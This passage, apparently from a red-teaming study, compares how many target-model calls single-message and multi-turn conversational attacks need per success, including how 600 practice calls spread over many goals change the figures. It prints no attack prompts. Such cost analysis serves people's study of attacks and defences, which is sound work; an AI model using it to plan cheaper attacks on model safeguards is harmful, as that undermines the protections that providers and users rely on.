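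The row for practice also affects the comparison. Without it, single messages took about 33 target calls per success and conversations about 28. Including the 600 practice calls raises the figure for conversations to about 39. If an attacker spread the same practice over 1,000 similar goals, conversations would take about 29 calls per success, again fewer than single messages.
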